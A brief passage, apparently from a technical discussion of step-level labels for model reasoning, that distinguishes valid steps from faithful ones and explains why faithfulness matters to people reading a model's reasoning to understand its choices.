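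None of the step labels described here measure whether a model's steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. This matters less for proofs, since a valid proof establishes its theorem however the model found it. But someone who reads a model's reasoning to learn why it chose an action needs the steps to be faithful as well as valid.
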